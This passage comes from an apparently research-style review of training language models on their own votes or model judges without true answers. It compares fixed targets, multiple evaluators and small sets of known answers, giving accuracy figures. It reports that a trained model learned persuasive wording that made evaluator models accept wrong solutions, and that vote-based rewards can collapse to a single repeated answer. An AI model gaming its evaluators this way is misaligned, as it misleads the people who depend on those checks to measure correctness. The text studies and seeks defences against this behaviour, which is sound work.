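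The evidence that such tests are needed comes mainly from forecasting. Paleka and colleagues' adjusted forecaster became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on the others. Pres and colleagues hope that training on a wide range of relations will carry over to new ones, just as training on some instructions helps models follow others, but they offer no experiment to support this. A held-out rule also stops being an independent test if developers keep choosing the model version that does best on it. Adding more rules of logic will not expose a coherent set of false beliefs, such as those of a character like Alice.

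### Targets that do not move

The stock answer earns a reward only because the votes change along with the model. If developers take the votes once from the original model and keep them fixed, a model that starts answering 12 to everything loses its reward on every question where the original majority gave a different answer. Fixed targets make new errors visible during training, but they preserve every error in the original votes, including the 12 in the example with eight answers.

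Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed targets made training stable, with accuracy about equal to the peak reached with ordinary voting. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) found only a small improvement from fixed targets in *RESTRAIN*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems. Its average accuracy over six tests was 43.1% with fixed targets, 42.2% with changing votes and 51.4% with true answers.

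Their own method reached 51.0% without true answers. It gives some weight to minority answers, penalises all the answers to a problem when agreement is very low, and reduces the influence of problems on which the original model gave inconsistent answers. The near tie with true answers is partly due to an unusually good result on one science test. On the four maths tests alone, their method averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for true answers.

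Fixed targets work best where errors are scattered. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to draw routes through mazes. They fixed the targets because a model trained on changing targets can settle on answers that agree but are wrong. The share of valid routes rose from 59.1% to 95.6%, close to the 98.9% they got with true answers. Wrong routes differed between attempts, so they rarely won a vote. When the task was to mark the object that a phrase describes, the attempts shared many errors. Even pixels marked in all ten attempts belonged to the right object only 64.6% of the time.

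Fixed targets also have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, but training on them produced much less of the useful change in the model.

### Independent sources

A second source can expose an error that the first one misses, as long as it does not make the same error. Rentschler and Roberts tried this by averaging the judgements of four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model being trained learned wording that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong solutions.

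This result is worse than the evaluators' ordinary error rates would suggest. If two judges share a weakness on only one answer in a thousand, a random sample of answers will rarely reveal it. But training makes answers with higher rewards more common, so the model can learn to exploit that weakness routinely. Developers would need to check each answer against a source that the answer's wording cannot influence, such as a calculator, a measurement or a bank statement. The experiment with four language models is evidence against using more judges of the same kind, but it did not test such sources.

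### A few known answers

Known answers can expose consistent errors that every model shares. Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the right answers to a small share of the training problems. With answers to 10% of them, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run that had ended in collapse without any. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithmic reward may be one reason why so few problems with known answers were enough. Persuasive wording that raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator is given the right answer and the probability falls from 90% to 1%, the reward drops by 4.5. One problem with a known answer can therefore outweigh dozens without one. A reward that counted only "yes" or "no" might require more problems with known answers. The experiment also covers just one small model and one set of school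 maths problems.

Shafayat and colleagues used known answers only to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak at that point. This method detects the collapse but does not correct errors the model had before it.

A small sample was enough because the collapse affected nearly every question. A false belief that affects only 1% of questions is much harder to find. A random sample of 174 questions would miss all of them about 17% of the time, and one or two wrong answers would not reveal a pattern.

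The known answers must also come from questions on which the truth and its rivals differ. If Alice is wrong only about companies, a thousand known answers about animals and films can't show whether a probe is following the truth or Alice, though one about a company could.
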